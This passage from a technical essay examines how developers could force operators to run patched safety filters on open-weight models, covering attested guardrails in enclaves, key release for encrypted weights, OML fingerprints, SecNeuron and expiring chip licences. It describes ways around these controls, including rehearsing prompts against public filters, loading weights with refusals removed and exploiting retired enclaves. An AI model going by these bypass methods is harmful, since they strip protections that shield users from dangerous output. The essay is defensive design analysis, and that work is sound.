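| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a response to a chat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing a response to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating the report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took the user about five milliseconds. Jin and colleagues give an average increase of 34%, which matches the two chat rows, but the average across all four rows is 30%. These percentages are rough because the times varied a lot between responses. Someone chatting with the agent would probably tolerate the delay, especially since Loki's web search is by far the slowest part, with or without an enclave.

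The server cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), compared with $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month) for a small ordinary server that could run the agent. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold its entire operating system and software in memory.

Neither price includes running a language model, because the enclave sent all its model requests, including those for Llama Guard 3, to outside services. The enclave's report shows that the wrapper sent the text to a named service and followed its own rules when the verdict came back, but not that the service really used Llama Guard 3. To prove that, the operator would have to run the classifier in an enclave too, which would raise the cost above these figures.

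### What a valid proof does not show

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. Its reports were equally valid whether the guardrail was right or wrong. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe chat messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. Loki did better, catching 81% of the false claims, but 29% of the claims it rejected were true.

A filter that approved everything would also produce valid reports, and so would filter 1.3, which has a gap in Portuguese. The school needs separate evidence that filter 1.4 works, such as the test results the developer published with it.

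An operator can also attack a guardrail that is running as promised. Since its code is public, he can try different wordings on his own computer until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose operator has learned how to fool the guardrail, so the agent presents misleading advice with a valid proof.

A bug in the wrapper is another danger. The agent is loaded after the measurement, so if it can run commands inside the enclave, it might switch off the guardrail without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the operator add only text instructions, not executable code. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable code inside the enclave among the threats its enclave technology does not protect against.

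Most users can't judge a guardrail by reading its code, so Jin and colleagues hope that researchers and testers will agree on which ones are best practice. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes three levels of review, carried out by the organisation itself, an outside reviewer, or the wider community. An outside reviewer could examine a secret filter and certify its measurement. Keeping the filter secret would make it harder for operators to rehearse attacks, but the school would have to trust the reviewer's account of what the filter does.

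### Every patch changes the measurement

Attestation detects changes to the code, including patches. If the school's software accepts only the measurement for filter 1.3, it will reject the company's server as soon as the company installs 1.4. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private computing infrastructure, lists software updates among the unsolved challenges for attested safety filters.

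There are three ways to let a verifier accept new code:

| Method | When filter 1.4 comes out | Whom the school has to trust | How to stop accepting filter 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list of measurements | The list's keeper adds a measurement | The keeper, and the people who inspect the listed code | The keeper removes the old measurement |
| Named signer and version floor | The school does nothing | The signer, for this version and every later one | The school raises the floor |
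| Small fixed loader | The loader records a new hash for the filter | The loader's authors, and a list or signer for the filter | The school rejects the old filter's hash |

**A published list** gives the school the most control, because someone can examine filter 1.4 before its measurement goes on the list. But the list can grow long. If one measurement covers the serving software, the filter and the model, then five versions of the software, four filters and ten models make 200 possible measurements. Whoever keeps the list also has to withdraw old entries quickly. A public log that never deletes anything can't do this alone, so the school needs a separate list of measurements that are still acceptable. The Update Framework's signed lists with expiry dates would suit this.

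**A version floor** is easier to run. The school sets its software to accept any code the developer has signed with a security version of, say, 4 or higher. Filter 1.5 then works on the day it comes out, but the school has agreed in advance to accept code that anyone outside the developer may not have seen. *Transparency has value*, a blog post on attestation, describes a component that moves from version 1.0 to 1.1 while its security version stays at 1, so the verifier can't tell from the security version what changed. If a developer fixes a safety flaw but forgets to raise the security version, the flawed and corrected versions both pass.

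**A fixed loader** separates the code that rarely changes from the code that changes often. Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the general method with a computer's startup sequence. A program in permanent memory measures the next program before starting it, and that program measures the operating system. The final report contains a separate set of measurements for each layer, and no layer may alter what the previous one recorded about it. In the school's case, the hardware would measure the loader, which would hash filter 1.4 before running it and add the hash to the report.

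The loader's own measurement can then stay the same through many patches, and experts can focus on one small program. If the loader records the serving software, filter and model separately, the 200 measurements in the earlier example become 19. The developer still has to state which of the 19 parts work together, to prevent mix-and-match attacks. A bug in the loader would also undermine every report it helped produce.

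The school must still decide whether to accept the filter hash that the loader recorded, so in practice a loader also needs one of the other two methods. The AI company Anthropic describes such a combination for keeping users' data confidential. Its small loader accepts only programs signed by the company's secure build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

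A fixed loader with a short, signed list of current filters is probably the best arrangement for a safety filter that changes every few weeks. This arrangement suits a written policy particularly well, because the loader can record the hash of the policy file and the school can read the policy itself.

### Apple's public log of releases

The best-known system of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a set of servers designed so that even Apple's staff can't read users' data. An iPhone sends PCC the requests that are too demanding for the AI model on the phone. Apple does not use PCC to run open weights for outside operators, but a developer could adapt PCC's release process for safety filters.

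Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple records the measurements of all PCC code in a public log that it can add to but not secretly edit. Before sending a request, the phone checks each server's attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching measurement can read it. This check is automatic, so users don't need to know about attestation.

Apple also promises to publish the software behind each log entry within 90 days, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. Researchers can download it, run it on a Mac, and use the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to list releases, check that the log is consistent, and modify the software to see how it behaves. But a release could handle requests for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. That would be too slow for emergency safety patches, because the developer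 might replace a filter before anyone else had looked at it.

Everyone also has to see the same log, or its keeper could show the school one list and a researcher another. *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026) describes the usual defence, in which independent *witnesses* check that entries have only been added to the log and that everyone sees the same version.

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute (PCC) would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control of the software and that its devices trust only code Apple has approved. PCC therefore combines a named signer, Apple, with a public list.

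Apple added two protections for hardware it doesn't own. It keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, and for parts that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple also built the software that manages these machines as open source. In June, Apple had not yet put all the protections in place. It planned to add them over the summer and to update its security guide later in the year.

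ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, has recorded a revised contents list for the guide that includes a chapter on settings and files Apple can use to change a server's behaviour after it has started. If a safety filter copied PCC's design and treated its policy as an ordinary setting, an operator might be able to change the policy without changing the measurement. The policy should be in the measured code, or the loader should record every new version.

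Public releases have already helped an outside researcher find a flaw. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that one of the security company's researchers had used Apple's research tools to find a weakness in PCC's software that threatened its privacy guarantees. Apple paid him $150,000, which Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) also reported. The flaw was in code that Apple had published and signed. A correct measurement would have identified that code without revealing the flaw.

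### Rebuilding the program from its source

People review a program's source code, but an enclave measures the program compiled from it. Apple publishes all of PCC's compiled programs but the source for only some of them, so researchers have to work out much of what PCC does from machine code. An open-source filter should be easier to inspect, as long as the running program was compiled from the published source.

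Tinfoil uses an outside service, the code-sharing site GitHub, to make this connection. For each new release, GitHub builds the enclave's software from the public source, calculates the expected measurements, signs them, and publishes them in Sigstore's log. Tinfoil therefore can't change the code without changing the measurement that users expect.

Users must still trust GitHub's build. Tinfoil acknowledges in its documentation that the log proves which program GitHub built, but not that the program matches the source. Tinfoil therefore makes its builds *reproducible*, meaning anyone who builds the same source gets exactly the same file. An auditor can repeat the build and compare its measurement with the one in the log. Ordinary builds of the same source often produce different files for harmless reasons, such as including the time of the build in the file.

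*Transparency has value* puts less weight on exact reproduction, arguing that if a developer provides the source and the complete set of build tools, people can trust that the program came from that source and those tools even if a second build differs slightly. That may be enough when everyone trusts the company that ran the build. Reproducible builds are worth the extra work for a safety filter that schools in many countries rely on, because one independent auditor can expose a false claim by the developer or the build service.

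Reproducible builds don't help much with a classifier's weights, because training is hard to repeat exactly. An auditor can only test how the classifier behaves and check that operators are using the tested weights.

### Tying the weights to the report

The hardware measures an enclave when it starts, but the serving software loads the model's weights from disk afterwards. An operator could therefore start the approved software and load a model whose refusals had been removed, and the measurement would not change.

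Tinfoil (2026) solves this with Modelwrap, an open-source tool that divides the model's files into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 of them fit in a new block, which the tool also hashes. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the *root hash*. The resulting structure is a *Merkle tree*, or hash tree.

A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks. Their hashes fill about 267,000 blocks, and the hashes of those fill about 2,100. Repeating the process gives 17 blocks, then one. Changing any number in the model changes the root hash. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files, and the computer can check one block by following its path up the tree instead of hashing all 140 gigabytes again.

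Tinfoil puts the root hash in the enclave operating system's startup settings, which the hardware measures. Whenever the serving software reads a block from disk, the operating system checks it against the tree. If the block doesn't match, the software gets an error instead of the data. The report covers even weights that the enclave hasn't loaded yet, because the measured code can read only weights that match the root hash.

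Modelwrap checks each block of the model as the enclave reads it, which protects against an operator who changes the files after the software has checked their signature. CoSAI advises checking a model again just before loading, but that leaves a short gap in which the files could still be changed. With Modelwrap, loading a model from fast disks took about 80% longer. Answers were no slower afterwards, because the weights were already in the graphics processor's memory.

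The same method would fill the gap in Jin and colleagues' experiment. An operator could run Llama Guard 3 inside the enclave and put its root hash in the report. Adding the main model's root hash would let users know that the model still had the refusals its developer trained into it. A patch to either model would change its root hash, and the verifier would have to accept the new hash through a list, a signer or both.

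Tinfoil uses one standard software image with many models, much like a fixed loader. The overall measurement still changes with each model because it includes the root hash. Anyone can download a public model's weights and calculate the root hash. An operator can also use Modelwrap with private weights, but users then learn only that the model hasn't changed, not which model it is.

### The second copy

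The school learns which filter handles its own pupils' questions, assuming nobody has forged the report or broken into the hardware. The report doesn't cover the company's other machines. The company could run filter 1.4 in an enclave for the school, run the same open weights with no filter for everyone else, and still send the school accurate reports.

Attestation therefore helps willing operators most, because it lets them prove they installed a patch. It can also influence negligent operators if someone they depend on asks for proof. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses to deal with computers without proof that they are in good order. A school could require a current report in its contract, and the company would have to install filter 1.4 or lose the customer. If no customer asks for proof, attestation gives the company no new reason to update.

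People who don't need to prove which safety code they are running lose little openness, since they can still download, change and run the model on any suitable computer. An operator who wants to prove it needs a machine with an enclave, and has to either publish the safety code or let a reviewer inspect it.

None of this affects the man who wanted instructions for poisons. He is both the operator and the only user, so nobody asks him for a report. He can run the model without an enclave, because the weights work just as well on an ordinary computer. To stop him, the developer would have to release the weights in a form that doesn't run without the safety code, for example by encrypting them and sending the key only to an approved enclave.

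## Making the weights unusable without the safety code

A developer can publish only an encrypted copy of the weights. Anyone may download the file, but nobody can run it without the key. In *key release*, the developer's server sends the key only to an enclave whose attestation report shows approved safety code. This makes attestation a condition for running the model, rather than a way of informing customers.

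*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how to build such a system. The paper's aim is to let a model's owner use someone else's computers without that person being able to copy the weights. The same mechanism can also keep a safety filter from being removed.

### From the encrypted file to an answer

Suppose the company behind the school's homework assistant downloads a model in this sealed form, at a time when filter 1.3 is current. The process then has seven steps:

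1. **Encryption.** Before release, the developer encrypts the weights with a random *data key*. It encrypts the data key with a second key that stays on its key server, and publishes the encrypted data key with the weights.
2. **Starting the enclave.** The company starts an enclave containing the serving software and filter 1.3. This program holds no secrets, because anyone could take it apart and find them.
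3. **Report.** The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. It keeps the secret one and puts the public one in its attestation report.
4. **Check.** The key server verifies the report and compares the measurement with its list of approved code. It should also refuse any enclave in debug mode, which would let the company watch the program run.
5. **Release.** The server decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The company's machine passes this message along but can't read it.
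6. **Loading.** The enclave decrypts the weights into protected memory.
7. **Answer.** A pupil's question enters the enclave. The filter checks it, the model writes an answer, the filter checks the answer, and the enclave sends it out.

The company can switch the enclave off, but it can't remove the filter and still use the model. This holds only if the approved program provides no way to use the model without the filter and never writes the decrypted weights outside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone involved to be able to audit the program's source code.

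The filter itself is no better than before, and an operator can still look for wordings that get past it.

### Raising the version floor

When the developer learns that filter 1.3 misses Portuguese requests for poisons, it releases filter 1.4. It then sets its key server to give the key only to enclaves running filter 1.4 or later, so nobody has to download the weights again.

Suppose the travel agency that never reads notices is running the same sealed model. The next time its server restarts, the booking assistant won't start again until someone installs filter 1.4. An outage is much harder to ignore than a notice, so key release works well on negligent operators. It also stops hostile operators from returning to filter 1.3 or running the model without a filter, as long as the hardware and the approved program remain secure.

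Pattern Labs and Anthropic arrive at a similar rule for a different reason. When an owner retires an enclave program because of a security flaw, the owner must also remove that program's access to the key. Otherwise an attacker can start the old program, exploit the flaw and reach the weights. They call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. They don't discuss safety filters, but removing access to the key would retire filter 1.3 just as well.

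How quickly the developer should raise the floor depends on the flaw. If the filter misses some requests, the developer can give operators a few days to test the new version, because each copy will be fixed once it updates. If the flaw lets an attacker run their own code inside the enclave, the developer should raise the floor at once, because the attacker may copy the decrypted weights, and no later change to the floor will affect that copy.

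Anyone who can edit the key server's rules can also decrypt the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, an attacker takes over the owner's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and gives himself permission to use the key. A developer should therefore require several people to approve a change to the floor, as it would for signing a patch.

They compare three places to keep the key server. The last column is an inference about patching, which their paper doesn't cover.

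| Location | Advantage | Main risk | Raising the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easiest to set up, often with built-in support for enclaves | The provider, or a thief with the owner's account, can change the rules | Immediate |
| A machine the developer controls | The cloud provider can't change the rules | The developer has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly | Immediate |
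| Inside the enclave that runs the model | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, especially if the enclave has no permanent storage | Slower, because the developer has to replace or instruct a key service on someone else's machine |

Keeping the key inside the enclave protects best against theft, and a RAND report effectively requires it for the most dangerous models. But it is the least convenient arrangement for patching.

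### Running sessions and offline machines

Raising the floor affects only later requests for the key. An enclave that started last month with filter 1.3 already has the weights in memory and could keep using the old filter until someone restarts it.

Raising the minimum filter version affects enclaves that are already running only if the developer built an expiry date into the approved program before release. For example, the key could come with a seven-day lease that the enclave renews every day. After the developer raises the minimum above filter 1.3, the server refuses to renew leases for that version, and every enclave still using it erases the weights within seven days.

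A shorter lease removes the old filter sooner but makes the model more vulnerable to outages. With a seven-day lease renewed daily, a copy that loses contact with the developer keeps working for six to seven days. With a one-hour lease, a key server outage lasting an afternoon would stop every copy. The lease also needs a clock that the operator can't turn back, and the enclave must not save the key in a form that an old version could reuse after a restart.

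The operator of a machine with no internet connection could carry the enclave's report out on a memory stick and bring the encrypted key back. The enclave would have to stay on in the meantime because its secret key exists only in memory. A hospital with an isolated network might do this every three months, with a three-month lease, but the developer would have to accept that a flawed filter could stay in use there for up to three months.

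For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server disconnected except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. That gives attackers fewer chances, but it fits poorly with daily renewals from thousands of operators.

### Who controls the key in three designs

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes AIGovTool, a 2023 working demonstration of this kind of control. The start-up built it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. The tool lets a "custodian" lease a model to a "borrower", who runs it on their own machine but must not get the weights.

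The borrower's enclave starts without the model. It sends an attestation report to the custodian's server, which checks the report and then sends the model over an encrypted connection. Before each answer, the enclave confirms with the server that the user has requests left in their allowance. A user who has none left must wait for the custodian to extend the allowance.

The same check also serves as an off-switch. If the custodian shuts down its server, the enclave can't get approval and refuses every request. This takes effect within one request, faster than any lease, but it stops both good and bad operators. The same thing happens if the server fails or the custodian goes out of business.

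The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a medical image model far smaller than a modern language model, on an Intel server processor. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) acknowledges that the system was not necessarily ready for use, because ordinary processors are slow for AI and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Mithril Security has since stopped maintaining BlindAI, the software used in the demonstration.

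*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) outlines a design in which the enclave checks the owner's signed permission for every question and decrypts the weights only if that permission is valid.

| | Mithril Security | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Cheng and colleagues' enclave version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Leasing a model to an untrusted borrower | Protecting weights and users' data while the model runs | Charging for and controlling each use |
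| When the owner decides | Before sending the model, then before every answer | When the enclave requests the key | Before every answer |
| How the owner stops a copy | Shuts down its server | Removes the enclave program's access to the key | Stops issuing permissions |
| Updating a safety filter | No procedure | Withdraws flawed enclave programs, with no mention of filters | No procedure |
| Stage | Working demonstration | Design principles | Outline of an algorithm |

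None of the three explicitly covers safety updates. A developer could add them to the first by accepting only the measurement of the newest enclave program, and to the second by including the filter's version in the key server's rules. The necessary components exist, but a developer who claims to have a patchable sealed model should be able to show a test in which an old filter loses access and a new one gains it.

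### OML's permission for every question

Cheng and colleagues describe an OML ("open-access, monetizable and loyal") model, which people can run on their own machines but only with the owner's permission for each use. Enclaves are only one way to build such a model.

The user's software computes a hash *h(x)* of the question *x* and sends it to the owner. If the owner agrees, it uses its secret key *k* to compute a permission string

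$$p_x = \sigma(h(x), k),$$

where σ works like a digital signature. The user then gives both the question and the string to the modified model. Because the string depends on the question's hash, the user can't reuse it for another question.

If *M* is the original model and *d* measures the difference between two answers, the modified model has to satisfy

$$d(M_{\text{OML}}(x, p_x), M(x)) \le \varepsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad d(M_{\text{OML}}(x, p), M(x)) > \varepsilon_2 \ \text{ for any invalid } p,$$

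with ε₂ greater than ε₁. With permission, the user gets almost the original answer. Without it, he gets a noticeably worse one.

Per-request permission would let the owner put a patch into effect extremely quickly. The owner could refuse any request that came without proof that filter 1.4 had checked it, and no old session would last beyond a single answer. Without such a proof, the owner can still limit who uses the model and how often. But the owner can't tell from the hash alone whether a question is about poisons, so applying a rule about content would mean seeing the question, and much of the privacy would be lost.

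Checking the permission is easy, but a user who has the whole program can delete a separate check as easily as a filter. The check therefore has to be built into the model's calculations so that removing it ruins the model.

### What OML can and cannot guarantee

Cheng and colleagues set two security goals and prove three results about them. An attacker who has the modified model and some authorised answers should not be able to build a copy that works without permission, or to forge permission for a new question.

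First, no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because he can reconstruct the model from those answers alone.

The second is more encouraging. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour produced a given scrambled version. If it exists for AI models, and nobody can forge the permissions, a scheme exists that meets both goals. This shows that such a scheme is possible in principle, and Cheng and colleagues look for practical substitutes.

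The third result concerns how many authorised answers an attacker needs. Under certain assumptions, he can train a copy with average squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once he has

$$N \ge C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

answers. Here *d* measures how complex the model is (it isn't the distance *d* above), and *C* is a constant. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many answers. An owner who wants to prevent copying has to keep each attacker below a limit of this form, but the theorem gives no value for the constant, and staying below the limit doesn't guarantee safety. Another attacker might learn faster, or several users might pool their answers. The problem also affects enclaves, since an operator can save the answers that leave one and train an unfiltered model on them.

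Cheng and colleagues compare four ways to enforce permission before the model answers:

| Method | How it works | Speed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Spreads the check through the model and scrambles the program | Almost no slowdown | A skilled attacker may undo it, and no proof says otherwise |
| Enclave | Checks the permission in protected hardware before decrypting the weights | Moderate slowdown | Depends on the chip maker and the hardware |
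| Homomorphic encryption | Calculates on encrypted numbers, so that only the owner can decrypt the answer | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | Far too slow for large language models |
| Hybrid, called Melange | Puts a small essential part in an enclave or under encryption and obfuscates the rest | Depends on the size of the protected part | Only as strong as the methods it combines |

With homomorphic encryption, an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. The safety layer would be patchable, because the owner could filter each answer when decrypting it and replace the filter at any time. But the owner would then see the user's answers, which people who run models locally usually want to avoid.

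Their view that enclaves couldn't hold large models is out of date. They wrote that suitable graphics processors weren't yet commercially available, but enclaves now extend to processors that run models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Fingerprints and penalties in OML 1.0

OML 1.0, the version Cheng and colleagues built, relies on detection and penalties instead of locking the model. They chose this approach because the stronger locks were too slow or needed special hardware, and obfuscation gave no firm guarantee.

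Before release, the owner fine-tunes the model to give a specific secret answer to each of a set of secret questions. Each question and its answer form a *fingerprint*. A company that hosts the model signs a licence, pays a deposit and agrees to get permission for every use. Inspectors then pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives the secret answer and the log contains no permission for that request, the company loses some of its deposit.

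If a company hides a share α of its requests, *n* independent fingerprint questions catch it with probability

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^n.$$

A company that hides 10% of its requests has an 88% chance of being caught after 20 questions and a 99.5% chance after 50. Ordinary requests run at normal speed.

The researchers could add around 1,000 fingerprints to a model with about 7 billion parameters while keeping its accuracy near the original level. When the model held up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. Inspectors may still run out of usable fingerprints, because a company sees the questions it receives and could learn to recognise the ones they have already used.

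Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" because the penalty comes after the misuse. It suits companies that run a public service and have a deposit to lose. Someone who wants instructions for making poisons will run the model at home, where inspectors can't query it, and won't have paid a deposit. A fingerprint also identifies only the model, not the filter around it, so inspectors would need another test to check whether a company had installed filter 1.4.

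### SecNeuron's keys for separate tasks

*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) locks some of a model's abilities and leaves the rest open. Everyone downloads the same encrypted file, but a hospital might get the key for answering health questions and not the one for writing code.

The method works on *neurons*, the small calculating units inside a model. For each task, such as code, the researchers run sample texts through the model and record the average activity *I(t, n)* of each neuron *n* on task *t*. They then compute

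$$S(t,n) = I(t,n) - \lambda \max_{t' \ne t} I(t',n),$$

which favours neurons that are active on this task and quiet on the others. Suppose λ is 0.5. A neuron with activity 0.9 on code and 0.8 on maths scores 0.5 for code, while one with 0.7 on code and 0.1 on maths scores 0.65. The second neuron is the better one to lock, because maths depends on it less.

The developer encrypts each task's chosen neurons with that task's key. Neurons that two tasks share get a separate key, which users of either task can obtain. A second layer of encryption restricts the keys to users who meet conditions such as "is a hospital and has a licence". The user's software decrypts the permitted neurons and removes the others.

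The table shows how often the models predicted the next token correctly, as a percentage. Bold marks locked tasks.

| Model | Health | Email | Code | Maths | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, nothing locked | 47.2 | 60.7 | 71.7 | 65.8 | 55.9 |
| OPT-6.7B, two tasks locked | 46.3 | **28.9** | **25.0** | 62.1 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, nothing locked | 54.0 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, two tasks locked | **27.8** | 60.0 | **50.8** | 85.0 | 59.4 |
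| Gemma-2-27B, three tasks locked | **21.6** | **29.4** | **36.7** | 82.7 | 56.0 |

Wang and colleagues summarise their results as accuracy below 25% on locked tasks and a loss of no more than 2% on permitted ones, but their table includes worse results. Gemma still predicted 50.8% of code tokens correctly in one test with code locked, and both models lost 3.7 points on permitted maths.

A model can predict most tokens correctly and still be of little use, because a program with one wrong token in three will rarely run. When the researchers asked Gemma for code that could serve as ransomware, the unlocked model wrote it, while the locked one produced nothing meaningful. On a collection of malicious programs, locking the model reduced accuracy from 59% to 15%.

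To change a user's permissions for OPT-6.7B, the developer creates a new key in 0.006 seconds and sends 694 bytes, compared with 6.4 GB for the whole model. The user's machine then takes between 45 seconds and about three minutes to decrypt, depending on the method.

Like filtering the training data, the scheme requires the developer to choose the dangerous abilities before release, which is a drawback for a safety patch. It also works only on broad subjects. Wang and colleagues see little practical use in separating even Python from Java, so a developer couldn't use it to lock Portuguese-language requests for poisons and leave the rest of chemistry unlocked.

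The researchers argue that a user without the key would have to search 2¹²⁸ possibilities to recover a locked ability. That figure applies to recovering the original neurons, but an attacker might instead train replacements on a set of programs, much as people already undo trained refusals. The researchers didn't test this. Their description of the algorithm also mentions 64-bit keys, which would be far easier to search than the 128-bit keys in their security claim.

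### After the first decryption

A patch can constrain a hostile operator only if he still needs something from the developer after using the model once. The schemes differ greatly in this respect.

| Scheme | What the user has after authorised use | What has to hold for the lock to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Key release | Answers, while the weights stay in the enclave | Neither the hardware nor the approved program ever leaks the weights |
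| OML with permission built in | A model that needs new permission for each question | He can't remove the check or collect enough answers to train a copy |
| OML 1.0 | The complete working weights | He fears losing his deposit |
| SecNeuron | The decrypted neurons for every task he has had a key for | He doesn't keep them, or an enclave keeps them from him |

SecNeuron can therefore add an ability later but can't reliably take one away. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off some abilities when a child uses a family device. This works if the parents control the device and want the restriction, but an adult who wants to keep the unlocked model can save a copy. Users with keys for different tasks can also pool their neurons, and a group with all the keys can rebuild the whole model. The researchers rely on access rules and enclaves to handle these problems.

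Key release stops protecting all copies of an encrypted file if one operator extracts and leaks the data key, because anyone who has downloaded that file can then open it. Changing the second key on the developer's server doesn't help, because the file still opens with the old data key. The developer could encrypt a separate file for each operator, but a thief who extracted the weights themselves could still publish them.

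Publishing an encrypted file also gives attackers unlimited time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which someone stores encrypted weights until they can decrypt them with a stolen key or a better computer. With sealed open distribution, attackers don't have to steal the file. The lock probably only delays unrestricted access, perhaps for years, which may still give defenders enough time to prepare.

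### The cost on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors

Running a large model in an enclave used to slow it down considerably. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid (2026) of the company Confidential.ai, measures the slowdown on a recent server with an Intel Xeon processor and eight NVIDIA B200 graphics processors. It compares each test with the enclave protections on and off, using the same machine, disks and model files.

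| Task | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) on eight graphics processors | About 3% |
| The same model on four | About 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B on one, with modified serving software | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Qwen3-8B on one, with standard serving software | 34% to 39% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight, with short answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
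| Training on eight | 11% to 13% in the better settings, 24% in one low-precision setting |

The calculations hardly slow down. The delay comes from encrypting messages between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs. Each command to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay.

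How much speed an operator loses therefore depends heavily on his software. The fixes for the 34% to 39% loss weren't yet standard in common serving programs, so a willing operator who installs a sealed model without them might reasonably conclude that the safety scheme has made his server a third slower.

Loading the weights is slower too. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the graphics processor at 3.5 to 10 GB a second with protection on, depending on the test, and about 52 GB a second without it. A 140-gigabyte model would therefore take 14 to 40 seconds to transfer instead of about three. An operator waits this long each time he restarts for a patch, which is tolerable if patches come every few weeks.

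The researchers didn't test the enclave's security or measure how long attestation and startup take. A developer planning to raise the minimum safety requirement for thousands of operators at once would need to measure those times and the load on its key server. The results also apply only to data-centre equipment. A hobbyist with an ordinary gaming computer may not be able to run a sealed model at all.

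### Whether sealed weights are still open

The main objection to this approach is that it prevents most of the uses that make open weights valuable. People can't read the weights, compress the model for a laptop, merge it with another or fine-tune it as they like. Han and Takahashi found the refusal direction by recording the model's internal state, which a sealed model would hide. Researchers could check the developer's claims about the weights only by asking the model questions.

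The developer also gains power over everyone who depends on the model. It can use the key server to require filter 1.4, but also to demand a higher price or cut off a country. The Future of Life Institute imagines the United States leasing advanced models to its allies this way, and an ally might worry about losing access after a quarrel. If the developer closes down, the weights become useless when the last lease expires.

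Defenders of sealed weights reply that people could still run the model on their own premises and keep their data private. Under key release, the developer's server would receive only confirmation that an approved enclave had started, and would never receive a hospital's patient records, for example. Cheng and colleagues compare their proposal to compiled software, which people can run without seeing how it works.

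They also promise that a distributed model will be independent of its creator, which is difficult to reconcile with needing the creator's permission for every answer. If a model keeps working whatever its developer does, the developer can't force people to patch it.

Approved programs could restore some of the uses that sealing prevents. An enclave could fine-tune the model on a hospital's own records, with a separate filter in case the training weakened the model's refusals. It could also run approved research tools and release only their results. But researchers would need permission for each new kind of experiment, and the developer would decide which studies of its own model could go ahead.

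Sealed weights don't meet the usual definition of open weights, and developers shouldn't advertise them as open. They are closer to a hosted service that runs on the customer's computer, with more privacy and local control than an ordinary hosted service. They lack much of what open weights offer, but negligent operators can't ignore their patches and hostile operators can't easily remove them.

The exchange makes most sense for a model that the developer would otherwise not release at all. The developer could make the exchange fairer by letting an independent body approve changes to the version floor, leaving a copy of the key with a trustee in case the company fails, or promising to publish the key once equally capable open models are common.

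Sealing a model doesn't help if its unsealed weights are already public, so an operator who wants no filter can still use gpt-oss-120b or another strong open model.

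## Forcing updates through expiring chip licences

An operator who already has unsealed weights needs nothing more from the developer, but still needs a processor to run them. The largest models run well only on specialised AI chips, which few companies design. Some researchers therefore want to build the control into the chip, so that the chip stops working if its owner ignores updates for too long.

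The most detailed design of this kind is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) credits the original idea to David Dalrymple, one of its co-authors. This overview is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. Petrie and Aarne wrote the other two, on engineering and on international agreements.

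A flexHEG device puts an AI chip and a smaller *guarantee processor* inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the chip's activity and can block it. In the strongest version, all data and instructions for the chip must pass through the guarantee processor. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a response that wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. How well such enclosures withstand a skilled attacker is a separate question.

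The purpose is to let rival states check each other's claims about computing use. For instance, a country could prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. The guarantee processors would attach a running count of operations to the data that passes between chips, and the final count would cover the whole training run.

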